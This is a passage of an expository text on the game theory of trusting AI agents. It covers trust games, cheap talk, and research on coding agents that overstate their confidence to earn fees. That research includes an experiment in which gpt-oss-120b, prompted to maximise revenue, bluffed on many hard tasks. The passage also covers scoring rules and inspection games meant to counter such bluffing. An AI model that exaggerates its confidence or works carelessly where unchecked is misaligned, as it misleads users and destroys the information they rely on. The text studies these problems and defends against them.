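The trust game lies between these extremes. Both players can gain, but one can gain more by letting the other down. The earlier example of an engineer who cannot check the agent's work is a trust game. Razin and Feigh give the usual definition, in which a trustor decides whether to trust and a trustee decides whether to fulfil that trust. In the notation below, A is the trustor's payoff and B is the trustee's.

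| | Trustee fulfils trust | Trustee betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts | A₁₁, B₁₁ | A₁₂, B₁₂ |
| Trustor does not trust | A₂₁, B₂₁ | A₂₂, B₂₂ |

Four conditions define the game.

| Condition | Meaning | Engineer and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Betrayed trust is worse for the trustor than not trusting | −11 is below 6 |
| Improvement | Fulfilled trust is better for the trustor than not trusting | 9 is above 6 |
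| Temptation | The trustee gains more by betraying trust than by fulfilling it | 3 is above 1 |
| Mutual gain | The trustee prefers fulfilling trust to not being trusted | 1 is above 0 |

Some game theorists do not require mutual gain. Game theorists usually assume that A₂₁ = A₂₂ and B₂₁ = B₂₂, so if the trustor declines, neither player's payoff depends on what the trustee would have done. For example, the engineer gets 6 from writing the fix herself, however carefully the agent would have worked.

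When exposure and temptation hold, backward induction always leads the trustor to decline, as it did the engineer. If improvement and mutual gain also hold, both players would have done better had the trustor trusted and the trustee kept faith. People in experiments often do trust and keep faith, and researchers have pointed to concern for reputation, moral norms, returned kindness, guilt and dislike of inequality as explanations.

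Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007), in *The self-fulfilling property of trust*, tested another explanation, that people fulfil trust because they believe the other player trusts them. They asked trustors how confident they were that the trustee would fulfil their trust, then gave trustees evidence about that confidence and asked how they interpreted it. They found strong evidence of the effect. An engineer who shows confidence in a colleague may therefore get better work from him, but she can't assume the same of a coding agent unless its training has produced that response.

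### Whether trust requires temptation

Razin and Feigh object to the temptation condition, which allows trust only where the trustee would do better by betraying it. They find this cynical and expect such cases to be extremely rare between people and machines. In seven of the 34 everyday scenarios they wrote for an experiment, the story implied that the trustee would do better by honoring the trust. Alan Wagner, a roboticist whose work they build on, defines trust by the trustor's payoffs and beliefs alone. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019), Wagner, Robinette and Howard develop a risk-based framework for trust in robots and report that their experiments partly supported it and partly conflicted with it.

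Razin and Feigh also claim that the standard definition contradicts itself, because temptation and the backward-induction prediction of trust had a correlation of −0.96 in their data. But this correlation follows almost automatically from the definitions. If exposure and improvement hold and the trustee's choice matters only when she is trusted, backward induction predicts trust exactly when there is no temptation. Game theorists knew this when they chose the temptation condition, because they wanted to study why people trust even when backward induction predicts they won't.

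The dispute has practical consequences for the engineer. If hurried work saves the provider more than it loses in refunds and departing customers, the agent's side is tempted to hurry, and she needs to change its payoffs, for instance by paying only for fixes that still work a month later. If careful work earns the provider more, her remaining doubt is about the agent's ability, and she should look at its record. It therefore seems more useful to check each product for temptation than to make temptation part of the definition of trust. Temptation may also be more common than Razin and Feigh expect, since the provider pays for computation on every task.

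### The driver and the autonomous car

Razin and Feigh's main example, a driver deciding whether to trust her self-driving car, involves no temptation. They include feelings such as regret in her payoffs, so what the car would have done matters to her even when she doesn't trust it.

| | Car is trustworthy | Car is not |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts it | 50 | −100 |
| She drives herself | −50 | 30 |

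She gets −50 if she declines to trust a trustworthy car, because she has an accident at the wheel when the car would have driven safely, and 30 if she declines to trust an untrustworthy one, because she learns that she was right. The car's side gets 30 for fulfilling her trust and −50 for failing her. If she declines to trust the car, its side gets 20 if the car is trustworthy, because customers come to prefer the safer car after hearing of accidents at the wheel, and −10 if it is untrustworthy. The car's side does better by being trustworthy whatever she does, so by backward induction she compares 50 for trusting the car with −50 for declining, and she trusts it.

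That prediction treats the car's reliability as a choice, but a car whose cameras fail in fog has not chosen to be unreliable. She therefore also needs to know how reliable the car must be before she should trust it. If it is trustworthy with probability p, trusting it is worth 50p − 100(1 − p), and driving herself is worth −50p + 30(1 − p). The two are equal when 230p = 130, so her threshold is about 0.57. If p is 0.6, trusting is worth −10 and driving herself −18, so she should trust the car even though she expects a loss either way.

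Razin and Feigh analyse the same payoffs with interdependence theory, which the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed in the 1950s. The theory describes how far each player controls her own payoffs, how far the other player controls them, and how far they depend on the combination of both players' choices.

- Reflexive control is what she gains on average by trusting, if the car's two behaviours are equally likely. It is half of (50 − 100) − (−50 + 30), or −15.
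- Fate control is what she gains on average when the car is trustworthy, if her own two choices are equally likely. It is half of (50 − 50) − (−100 + 30), or 35.
- Bilateral control is what she gains when her choice matches the car's behaviour, by trusting a good car or refusing a bad one. It is half of (50 + 30) − (−100 − 50), or 115.

They divide each result by her most extreme payoff, 100, to get −0.15, 0.35 and 1.15. The driver therefore leans slightly against trusting, but matching her choice to the car's behaviour matters far more to her than what either side controls alone. For the car, they report 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, but the payoffs in their text give 1.1, −0.3 and 0.5. The published values would follow if the car's payoff of 20 were −20.

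Adding 100 to all the driver's payoffs doesn't change her decision, but her most extreme payoff becomes 150, so the scaling shrinks her reflexive control from −0.15 to −0.10. The threshold doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on ratios of differences between payoffs. It equals ½ − RC/(2BC), where RC is reflexive control and BC is bilateral control.

Razin and Feigh's trust index, adapted from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples, divides by fate control (FC) instead. It is ½ + RC/(2FC), or about 0.29 for the driver. They call trust freely given when the index is above 0.5 and forced or coerced when it is below, meaning that incentives have to overcome the trustor's reluctance. The engineer who can't check has an index of 0.15, but she is free to write the fix herself, so "coerced" is a misleading name for what may be an ordinary calculated risk.

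The threshold is the reliability she should demand of the car, assuming that it is equally reliable whether or not she engages it. The index instead assumes that the car's behaviour fails to match her choice with some probability t, so that it may fail when she trusts it and may have been safe when she doesn't. Trusting is then worth 50(1 − t) − 100t, and driving herself is worth 30(1 − t) − 50t. The two are equal at t = 20/70, or 0.29, which is the index, and she should trust the car only if mismatches are rarer than that. Trust is therefore easier to justify when the index is high, whereas a high threshold makes it harder. She can compare the threshold with the car's safety record, but not the index, because the record doesn't show how the car's reliability varies with her choice.

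In the standard trust game, the trustor's payoff from not trusting is the same whatever the trustee does. Fate control therefore equals bilateral control, and the index is exactly one minus the threshold, so it gives no information beyond the threshold. The engineer's threshold, for example, is 0.85 and her index is 0.15.

Both measures also depend on the person's alternatives. Thibaut and Kelley describe a "comparison level for alternatives", the standard set by a person's other options. Razin and Feigh model a better alternative as a reduction in reflexive control. If the driver could take a good train, and this lowered her reflexive control by 0.1, her threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.61 and her index would fall from 0.29 to 0.14. Poor alternatives have the opposite effect, so someone with no other way to get home may reasonably trust a car that she would otherwise refuse.

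### Two experiments on trusting

Razin and Feigh first tested these measures on choices between people. They used data from *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games*, which invited researchers to predict how people would play two-person games. The data came from 116 students who played 240 games with changing partners and without seeing each other's choices. Each student's pay depended on one game drawn at random. Half of the games were for fitting models and half for testing predictions. Razin and Feigh kept the games that satisfied exposure and improvement, whether or not they satisfied temptation, which left 47 for fitting and 59 for testing.

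Backward induction alone accounted for 75.3% of the variance in trusting and 97.6% of the variance in fulfilling trust. Trustees' choices almost exactly followed their own payoffs. Trustors were harder to predict, and payoffs did not explain their general bias towards trusting. On the test games, backward induction had a mean squared error of 0.043 for trustors, which a linear regression that included the interdependence measures reduced to 0.022. Models based on fairness and kindness mostly did little better than backward induction, or did worse.

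The two measures that best predicted trusting were the trust index and the trustee's reflexive control, which Razin and Feigh call commitment. In all these games, a player's payoff after a refusal was the same whatever the trustee would have done, so the index is one minus the ordinary threshold. The trustee's commitment is half of B₁₁ − B₁₂, which is temptation with its sign reversed. So the result does not favour interdependence theory over game theory as clearly as Razin and Feigh suggest. It does show that people respond to the size of these payoffs. Backward induction depends only on whether the trustee is tempted, while the students seem to have considered how strongly it was tempted and how much they stood to lose.

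The second experiment included machines and removed the restriction on payoffs. Sixty people recruited online each read eight of 34 scenarios, half with a human partner and half with a machine. They could, for example, let a stranger watch their luggage or follow a robot's directions in a fire. The scenarios covered nine kinds of risk, including physical, financial and privacy risks. Each came with a table of payoffs, which the researchers generated at random within limits set by the story. Participants only decided whether to trust their partner. An algorithm with some added noise chose the partner's response, even when the partner was described as human.

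Backward induction did much worse here. Razin and Feigh report that it explained 55.6% of the variance, but this looks like the share of decisions it predicted correctly, because each decision was a yes or no and their table gives an error of 0.446. That share is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and it can't be compared directly with the 75.3% from the first experiment.

They also report that machine-learning models using only the interdependence measures classified up to 100% of the decisions correctly. The perfect score belongs to a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies each case by the most similar cases it has stored. When tested on the data used to fit it, such a method can match each case to its own stored copy. Errors were more common in cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. The best model, a regression that combined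 interdependence measures with the backward-induction prediction, was wrong 34.8% of the time, compared with 44.6% for backward induction alone and 41.7% for a model that adds fairness and kindness.

In a decision tree fitted to the results, the first factor was bilateral control, or how much the participant gained by matching her choice to her partner's behaviour. The partner's commitment and the trust index came next, and with these three measures the tree classified 70% of the decisions correctly. The models fitted decisions about people and machines roughly equally well. Razin and Feigh take this as support for a single account of trust in both, without appealing to altruism or fairness.

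The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. Most participants said they paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story, increasingly so as they went through the scenarios. If they were mainly reading numbers, it would hardly matter whether the text mentioned a friend or a robot. Razin and Feigh acknowledge that some participants found the table confusing, that participants had to imagine much about the machines, and that nobody decided under time pressure. They also discuss experiments by David Dunning and colleagues, in which participants' decisions to trust were closer to what they felt they should do than to what they wanted to do. If people trust strangers out of respect but don't feel they owe a machine respect, trust in machines will need a separate theory.

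### An agent for each person

In all these games, one person faces one partner. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) considers a game among several people, each of whom can consult her own AI agent before playing. A person's payoff depends on everyone's actions and the state of the world, minus the cost of consulting her agent. The agent's payoff depends only on the state of the world and the transcript of their conversation. The agent may know things that she doesn't, but only she decides how to act.

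Under this assumption, the agent has no direct stake in what she does with its advice, unlike a human consultant, who might want a project to succeed because it will look good on his résumé. The payoff of 3 that the coding agent's side gained from an accepted fix would fit the model only if her acceptance was itself a message in the conversation. The assumption suits a chatbot that users rate at the end of a chat, but it suits a coding agent less well if the agent runs its own tests and sees the results, or if the provider trains it on which fixes users kept.

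In the simplest example, a person must choose between two email styles, each equally likely to be right. The right style is worth 5 to her and the wrong one −10. She can work out the answer by careful thought, but the effort reduces her payoff by 4, which leaves her with 1. She can instead ask an agent that is right 90% of the time and gains by reporting accurately. Asking reduces her payoff by 1, so her expected payoff is 4.5 − 1 − 1 = 2.5. She therefore asks the agent instead of thinking, which leaves her better off on average but makes her emails wrong one time in ten.

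Even a faithful agent can leave its user worse off if other people react to what she writes. In another of Immorlica and colleagues' examples, a student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and a professor knows which but an employer does not. Writing a strong letter of recommendation lowers the professor's payoff by 4, while writing a weak one leaves it unchanged. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one. The professor gains 10 if a strong student is hired. Suppose he also gains 6 if a typical student is hired.

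In the equilibrium where every strong student gets a strong letter, half of the typical students also get one, and the employer hires two-thirds of the students with strong letters. The professor's average payoff is 1.33. If an AI agent reduces the effort of writing a strong letter to the equivalent of 1 unit of payoff, the employer can hire only one in six students with strong letters, because at any higher rate the professor would write them for everyone. The professor's average payoff falls to 0.33, even though each letter takes less work.

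The agent's payoff can also differ from its user's without any ill will. Developers often judge a chatbot by how helpful its answers seem at the time, which may reward it for striking answers over balanced ones. Suppose an engineer asks which of two software libraries to use, and some striking fact always favours the newer one, whether or not it is better. An agent rewarded for striking facts will report that fact. The fact is true, but an engineer who understands how the agent works learns nothing from it about which library is better. Immorlica and colleagues give a numerical example in which accurate advice is worthless to a rational user for a similar reason. They note that asking users for ratings after they have seen the results might avoid the problem.

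The person may also have reason to mislead her agent. In one model of delegated search, only the agent knows which options are feasible, and it relies on her to describe what she wants. Its designer has added penalties to steer it away from certain results. Suppose a coding agent subtracts 5 from the value of any large rewrite, and the engineer values a small patch at 6 and a good rewrite at 9. If she reports these values truthfully, the agent compares 6 for the patch with 4 for the rewrite and delivers the patch. If she claims that any rewrite is worth 12 to her, it compares 6 with 7 and delivers a rewrite.

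Exaggerating gains her 3 if a good rewrite is feasible. If the only feasible rewrite is a bad one, worth 1 to her, the agent delivers that instead and she loses 5. She should exaggerate only if the chance of a good rewrite is above 5/8. If she knew exactly what was feasible and how the penalties worked, she could add 5 to the value of only the good rewrite and always get the option she liked best.

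## Confidence reports as strategic signals

Before an engineer decides whether to delegate a fix, a coding agent can exaggerate its chance of success, for example by reporting 90% confidence. If she could believe such reports, she would compare each one with her reliance threshold and delegate only the tasks worth delegating. But if the agent's side earns a fee whenever she delegates, it gains by making her believe the 90% figure whether or not it is true. How much she can learn from the report depends on these incentives and on how well the agent can judge its own chances.

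### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is non-binding, unverifiable, and has no direct effect on payoffs. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such a message can still be informative when the sender and receiver want similar things. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer the message has to be for the receiver to believe it, and beyond a certain point she learns nothing from it.

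Suppose the best amount of testing for a fix is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours, and only the agent knows the amount. The engineer wants to test for that long. The agent wants her to test for an hour longer, perhaps because its provider also sells testing tools. Each side loses the square of the gap between the hours it wants and the hours she spends. If she believed exact figures, the agent would add an hour to each one. But she can believe a report that says only whether the best amount is above or below 3 hours. She then tests for 6.5 hours or 1.5 hours, the averages of the two ranges. When the best amount is exactly 3 hours, the agent wants 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. Below 3 it prefers 1.5 and above 3 it prefers 6.5, so it never gains by lying. No more detailed report is believable, and if the agent wanted at least 2.5 extra hours, no informative report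 would be believable.

An agent that earns the same fee from every delegated task is harder to believe, because it wants the user to delegate however confident it really is. If every agent were like this and the user met each one only once, she should ignore their reports. A report can still be informative if some agents are honest, or if lying would lose the agent future business. Sobel showed in 1985 that a sender who expects to deal with the receiver again may tell the truth for a while to build credibility.

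### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti combine both possibilities in *The Confidence Game* (2026), which uses a software engineer and a coding agent as its example. Agents differ in honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports its true probability of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees. An able agent finds more of its tasks easy than a less able one does. The two traits are independent and never change, and only the agent knows its own. The user starts with a probability for each trait, and these beliefs are the agent's reputation.

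Each round has four steps:

1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and so knows its exact probability of success.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user pays the fee c and delegates, or does the task herself with effort e and always succeeds.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the agent succeeded. If she did the task herself, she learns nothing more about the agent.

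She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Her payoffs are the ones used to derive the simplest reliance threshold, which assumes no checking and no extra damage from failures. The agent gets c whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

The user sees outcomes only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid leaving evidence by getting her to reject it. Economists have studied this problem in other settings. In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his concern for his reputation can lead them to stop hiring him altogether. In most such models the expert has one hidden trait. Here the agent has two, and a single event can raise the user's belief in its honesty while lowering her belief in its ability. Doula and colleagues ran a pilot study of how users respond to an AI's stated uncertainty. They also call that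 uncertainty a strategic signal, but they hold the AI's reporting rule fixed.

### When to follow a high report

Under these conditions, the engineer's reliance threshold is again 0.7. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.4 on hard ones. If she knew which tasks were easy, she would delegate them for an average payoff of 8. She would write the hard ones herself for a payoff of 6, because delegating them would average only 3.

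Now suppose that every strategic agent reports high confidence on every task. Arghal and colleagues define a trust index for this case. It is the probability that the task is easy, divided by the probability that the task is hard and the agent is strategic. If θ is the agent's expected ability, meaning the probability that its next task is easy, and h is the probability that it is honest, the index is

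θ / [(1 − h)(1 − θ)].

This index gives the odds that a high report comes from an easy task. She should follow the report if those odds are above (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 1.5.

With an expected ability of 0.6 and an honesty of 0.5, the index is 0.6/(0.5 × 0.4) = 3. Three-quarters of high reports then come from easy tasks, and the agent succeeds after 77.5% of high reports. Delegating after a high report is worth 6.75, so she follows the report. With an expected ability of 0.5 and an honesty of 0.2, the index is only 1.25. The agent then succeeds after about 68% of high reports, so delegating is worth 5.78 and she writes every fix herself.

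Despite its name, this index is unrelated to Razin and Feigh's trust index, which depends only on the trustor's payoffs. This one depends on her beliefs about the agent, and her payoffs affect only the value it must reach for her to follow a high report. If an unnoticed failure did damage of 10, her reliance threshold would be 0.85 and the required index would rise from 1.5 to 9. At an expected ability of 0.6, she would then follow a high report only if she thought at least five agents in six were honest.

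### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose able agents find 80% of tasks easy, less able agents find 40% easy, and both kinds are equally common, so expected ability is again 0.6. Suppose also that the engineer expects strategic agents to report truthfully. She then takes a high report to mean that the task is easy. If the agent fails after a high report, she attributes the failure to the one-in-ten chance of failing on an easy task and thinks no worse of the agent's honesty.

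A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and fail without harming its reputation. If it admits that the task is hard, it loses the fee. The human's estimate of its ability also falls from 0.6 to 0.5, because less able agents face more hard tasks. A high report would have raised the estimate to 0.67. Because the agent gains by bluffing, she can't be right to expect honesty. Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game.

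The theorem rules out complete honesty, but the reports can still be useful. At an expected ability of 0.6 and an honesty of 0.5, the engineer averages 6 if she ignores the reports, 6.6 if she follows them and 7.2 if every agent is honest. Following the reports therefore gives her half the gain that fully honest reports would.

### Complete and partial bluffing

Whether a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task depends on how much a failure harms its reputation. The table below shows the engineer's beliefs after one round in which strategic agents always report high confidence. The last two index values are slightly lower than the formula gives, because after a high report she no longer treats honesty and ability as independent.

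| First round | Belief in honesty | Expected ability | Trust index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Low report, and she writes the fix | 1.00 | 0.50 | infinite |
| High report, and the fix works | 0.44 | 0.65 | 3.08 |
| High report, and the fix fails | 0.17 | 0.56 | 1.43 |

A low report convinces her that the agent is honest, since no strategic agent would send one. It also lowers her opinion of the agent's ability. A successful fix raises her opinion of the agent's ability but makes her less confident that it is honest. After a failure, the index is below 1.5, so the agent earns nothing in the second round.

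A strategic agent with a hard task must therefore weigh the fee it can earn now against the risk of losing the next one. Suppose the two fees matter equally. A bluff earns the current fee and has a 0.4 probability of succeeding, which would keep her trust and earn the next fee too, so it is worth 1.4 fees on average. Admitting the truth earns only the next fee, so the agent always bluffs. In general, it always bluffs if the current fee is worth more than 0.6 times the next one, where 0.6 is the probability that the bluff fails.

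Suppose the next fee counts three times as much as the current one, perhaps because it stands for all future business. If the engineer expected constant bluffing, a bluff would be worth 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2 and the truth would be worth 3. The agent would then report truthfully, but if she expected that, bluffing would not put the next fee at risk. In equilibrium, the agent bluffs on five out of six hard tasks. At that rate, one failure leaves the index at exactly 1.5, so she is indifferent about following the agent's next high report and does so with probability 4/9. A bluff is now worth 1 + 3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9) = 3, the same as the truth. If the next fee counted for even more, she would follow the agent's high report after a failure more often, but the agent would bluff just as much.

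A strategic agent bluffs more when it has a better reputation for honesty. The patient agent in this example bluffs on 61% of hard tasks if the engineer's belief that it is honest is 0.4, and on 83% if that belief is 0.5. At 0.6, a failure still leaves the index above 1.5, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. Some agents have such weak reputations that a high report loses the user's trust even if the task succeeds. These agents always bluff if the current fee is worth more to them than the next one, and otherwise bluff only some of the time.

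### When an agent under-reports

An agent could also report low confidence on a task it would probably complete. It gains nothing from this if the engineer delegates only after reports of high confidence. An agent would under-report only if the user treated low confidence as at least as good a sign of an easy task as high confidence.

Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, which makes it difficult for strategic agents to reverse the meaning of the reports. A reversal is possible only if h, the probability the user assigns to an agent being honest, is below one half. Strategic agents must also report high confidence more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, by at least h/(1 − h), which is 25 percentage points if one agent in five is honest. In the equilibria that Arghal and colleagues find, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence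 on some of the hard ones. Changing the fee, the effort or the value of the task does not relax the limit on h. These equilibria are mathematically sound, but a user seems unlikely to read reports this way unless she has learned to from experience with many such agents.

All these results assume that the user is myopic, meaning she never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. This assumption is reasonable if many users share what they know about the agent and each cares only about her own task. But a single engineer who planned to use the agent for a year would sometimes experiment.

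The proof for the first round also depends on which equilibria Arghal and colleagues allow. They exclude any in which both players would do better under another equilibrium of the final round. Without this condition, truthful reporting can be an equilibrium in the first round. The user could reject the agent in the second round if it had reported high confidence and trust it if it had reported low, which can leave the agent indifferent between the two reports. Excluding such equilibria seems reasonable, since the user would be refusing work that both sides wanted her to delegate.

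### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the rules, the user's current beliefs and its true probability of success, either 0.85 or 0.15. It had to choose which of the two numbers to report. They repeated this 4,000 times, across 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and ability and four weights on the first fee.

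The model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Since it had the true probability, poor self-knowledge can't explain the difference. But the prompt described the model as strategic, included an instruction to maximise its fees, and stated that a strategic agent's report need not be true. The result therefore applies to a model instructed to pursue revenue and doesn't establish how often coding agents bluff in ordinary use.

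The next table compares its bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate. Each weight is the share of the agent's total payoff that comes from the first fee. The equilibrium rate should jump only between weights of 0.45 and 0.65.

| Agent's reputation | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.45 | Weight 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Survives a failure: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
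| Lost after a failure: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Lost after a failure: equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too weak for any report to matter: model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The close match in the third and fourth rows is partly a coincidence produced by averaging. At the three lower weights, the equilibrium rate varied from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. The model also bluffed on about half of hard tasks when no report could have earned it anything. It bluffed more when the current fee mattered most, even when its reputation was secure and the equilibrium rate was already 100%.

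The agent's stated expectations help to explain this. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance that she would at 68% on average. It expected only 44% of the next fee even when nothing could damage its reputation. It acted consistently on these beliefs, but it underestimated how much it could overstate its confidence without penalty.

The 56% rate also depends on the prompt. The researchers tried several, and the one behind this figure, which made the model write out the payoffs it expected from each report, produced the least bluffing. Under another prompt, the rate was 86%.

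In a further experiment, the model had to judge its own chances of being correct. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them more than once, both on their own and as part of the game. Without the game, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, so it was already overconfident by 0.096. In the game, this gap doubled to 0.192. Average confidence rose by 0.035 and accuracy fell by 0.061, so higher confidence accounted for less than half of the increase. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why accuracy fell, so the doubling doesn't reliably measure strategic exaggeration.

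The reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without the game, the model's average confidence was 0.285 higher when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the game the difference was only 0.139. Answers with a reported confidence of at least 0.9 were right 87% of the time without the game and 74% in it. A user who had learned from ordinary use how accurate such answers were would have overestimated their accuracy in the game.

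### What bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues calculated the user's losses by giving the model's measured reports to a simulated user who updates her beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. No people took part in the experiments. They compared a naive user, who takes every report at face value, with a sophisticated user, who knows how often strategic agents bluff.

In the engineer's second case, the loss has two parts. Expected ability is 0.5, honesty is 0.2 and strategic agents always bluff. If every agent were honest, she would average 7, which is 1 more than she gets without an agent. With these agents, she averages 5.8 if she is naive, while a sophisticated engineer rejects the agent and gets 6. The naive engineer therefore loses 1.2, or 120% of what an honest agent would have gained her. She could recover 0.2 of this by being more sceptical. The other 1.0 is due to destroyed information,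 because she cannot tell which high reports are true, however sceptical she is.

With the language model's reports, the naive user lost 68% of the gains from delegation on average. Destroyed information accounted for 71% of that loss, so warning users about bluffing would recover less than a third of it. The share due to destroyed information rose from 59% when the user thought that one agent in ten was honest to 95% when she thought that nine in ten were.

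A larger share of able agents reduces the naive user's losses but doesn't eliminate them. If every agent is strategic and none is able, she loses 562% of the potential gains, so she would be far better off without the agents. She breaks even when 64% of agents are able, and still loses 36% of the gains when all agents are able. When more than 73% are able, she does better than a user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates how many agents are able, because that user rejects too many good ones.

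These figures depend on several assumptions. The researchers measured reports only in the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, an assumption that accounts for about two-thirds of the naive user's loss. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, but the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less when told it was less able. The loss varied from 68% to 85% across prompts. The finding that most of the loss is destroyed information is probably more robust than the exact percentages, since even a perfectly informed user can't recover what the reports no longer contain.

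### Paying for accurate reports

An engineer who suspects bluffing could refuse to pay for fixes that fail. This would discourage hurried work, but it would not stop an agent from bluffing about a hard task, because bluffing still earns it 0.4 on average and telling the truth earns it nothing. She would also have to charge the provider a penalty for each failure. If the agent earns 1 for each success, a penalty above 2/3 makes bluffing unprofitable in this example, and keeping the penalty below 9 leaves easy tasks worth accepting.

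A more general approach is to pay for the accuracy of the report. A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on her forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if she expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes. One such rule pays 25 × [1 − (outcome − report)²], where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that believes its chance of success is p but reports q expects to earn 25(p − q)² less than if it reported p. For example, an agent that believes its chance is 0.6 but claims 0.8 expects to earn 1 less.

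This is enough if the agent cares only about the score. But the report also determines whether the engineer delegates, and the agent earns a fee of 1 if she does. Suppose she delegates whenever it claims at least 0.7. If its true chance is 0.55, claiming 0.7 lowers its expected score by about 0.56 but earns it the fee of 1. Every agent with a chance above 0.5 will therefore claim at least 0.7, and she will delegate many tasks she should have kept.

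*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes cancelling the forecaster's outside interest. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park, and the forecaster is related to the owner of an indoor venue. The mayor should choose a payment that, added to the forecaster's gain from the decision, forms a proper scoring rule. The engineer could do this by subtracting 1 from the agent's score whenever she delegates, which leaves the agent with no stake in her choice.

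But she must know the size of that stake. If delegation also brings the agent's side another 0.5 in future business, an agent with a chance as low as 0.56 will still claim 0.7. Boutilier shows that such uncertainty limits how far the expert will misreport and how much the decision-maker can lose. The engineer could lose up to about 1.4 on such a task.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider a principal who can't cancel the agent's stake and can only choose when to approve its request to act. They prove that the principal's best approval rule always gives some agents a reason to misreport, provided the prize for approval isn't too large. The principal wants to approve every agent above the break-even probability and none below it, so an agent just below it can gain approval with a small lie.

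Their solution is to let agents exaggerate and set a higher threshold to compensate. In the example, the engineer should demand a report of 0.9. An agent whose true chance is 0.7 would lose 25 × 0.2² = 1 by claiming 0.9, which is exactly what delegation is worth to it. The loss is smaller for agents with better chances, so only those above 0.7 gain by making the claim. She therefore delegates exactly the tasks above 0.7, although many of the reports are false. The threshold of 0.9 doesn't depend on the mix of agents she faces. She can also approve gradually, with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at 0.9, but with any gentler slope the sorting is no longer perfect.

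The bar works only if the score matters enough to the agent. Even if an agent at the threshold claims certainty, its expected score falls by only 0.3² = 0.09, so the score needs a weight of at least about 11 to outweigh a fee of 1. The engineer would have to vary the agent's payment by more than the task is worth to her. A developer can use such a rule more easily, because training rewards aren't money. But gpt-oss-120b had no money at stake either, and it bluffed because a prompt gave it a different objective. Training for accurate reports will therefore help only if the model keeps reporting accurately when later instructions favour revenue.

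Scoring a report also requires knowing the outcome. Boutilier assumes that the decision-maker eventually learns what happened whatever she decided, as the mayor learns whether it rained. But if the engineer writes the fix herself, she never finds out whether the agent's would have worked. Lovén and Tarkoma cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that, when forecasts guide decisions, scoring preserves truthful reports only if every possible decision keeps some chance of being chosen. The engineer would therefore sometimes have to delegate a task after the agent told her it would probably fail.

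### Outside calibration records

The engineer could instead look at how often the agent succeeded for other people when it claimed to be confident. In her example, an honest agent succeeds after 90% of its high reports, while a strategic agent of average ability that always bluffs succeeds after only 70%. If the agent is this strategic type, about 20 delegated tasks with high reports would, on average, shift the odds towards that conclusion by a factor of 20. One engineer might need weeks to collect that many reports, but a large group of users could collect them in an hour.

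A record of this kind covers only the tasks that users delegated, so it can't show how often the agent reported low confidence on work it could have done. It may also come from conditions in which the agent's reports didn't affect its fees. On plain mathematics questions, gpt-oss-120b's overconfidence was 0.096, half its level when its reports did affect its fees. The engineer should therefore give more weight to records from paid work, where the agent's side stood to gain from her decision, than to scores from a benchmark where nothing depended on the answer.

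## Checking the agent's work

A long record of successes is a poor guide if the provider takes less care with fixes it expects nobody to check. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to follow a rule and the other chooses whether to spend resources on a check. According to *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015), Dresher proposed the first such game, for conflicts like those between an inspector and a smuggler or an employer and a worker.

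### An equilibrium with some carelessness

Suppose careful work always succeeds and careless work always fails. Carelessness saves the provider 1 in computation, but the provider loses 4 if the engineer catches it, perhaps because she complains in public and other customers leave. The provider's payoff for careful work is 0, and the engineer's payoffs are the same as before. Each cell of the table lists her payoff first.

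| | Provider is careful | Provider is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepts unchecked | 9, 0 | −11, 1 |
| Engineer checks | 8, 0 | 4, −3 |

As in the earlier game of careful and hurried work, one side always wants to switch, so no cell is an equilibrium. Let x be the probability that the provider is careless. Accepting the work unchecked is worth 9 − 20x to the engineer, and checking it is worth 8 − 4x. The two are equal when 16x = 1, so x = 1/16. Let y be the probability that the engineer checks. Carelessness is worth 1 − 4y to the provider and careful work is worth 0, so the provider is indifferent when y = 1/4.

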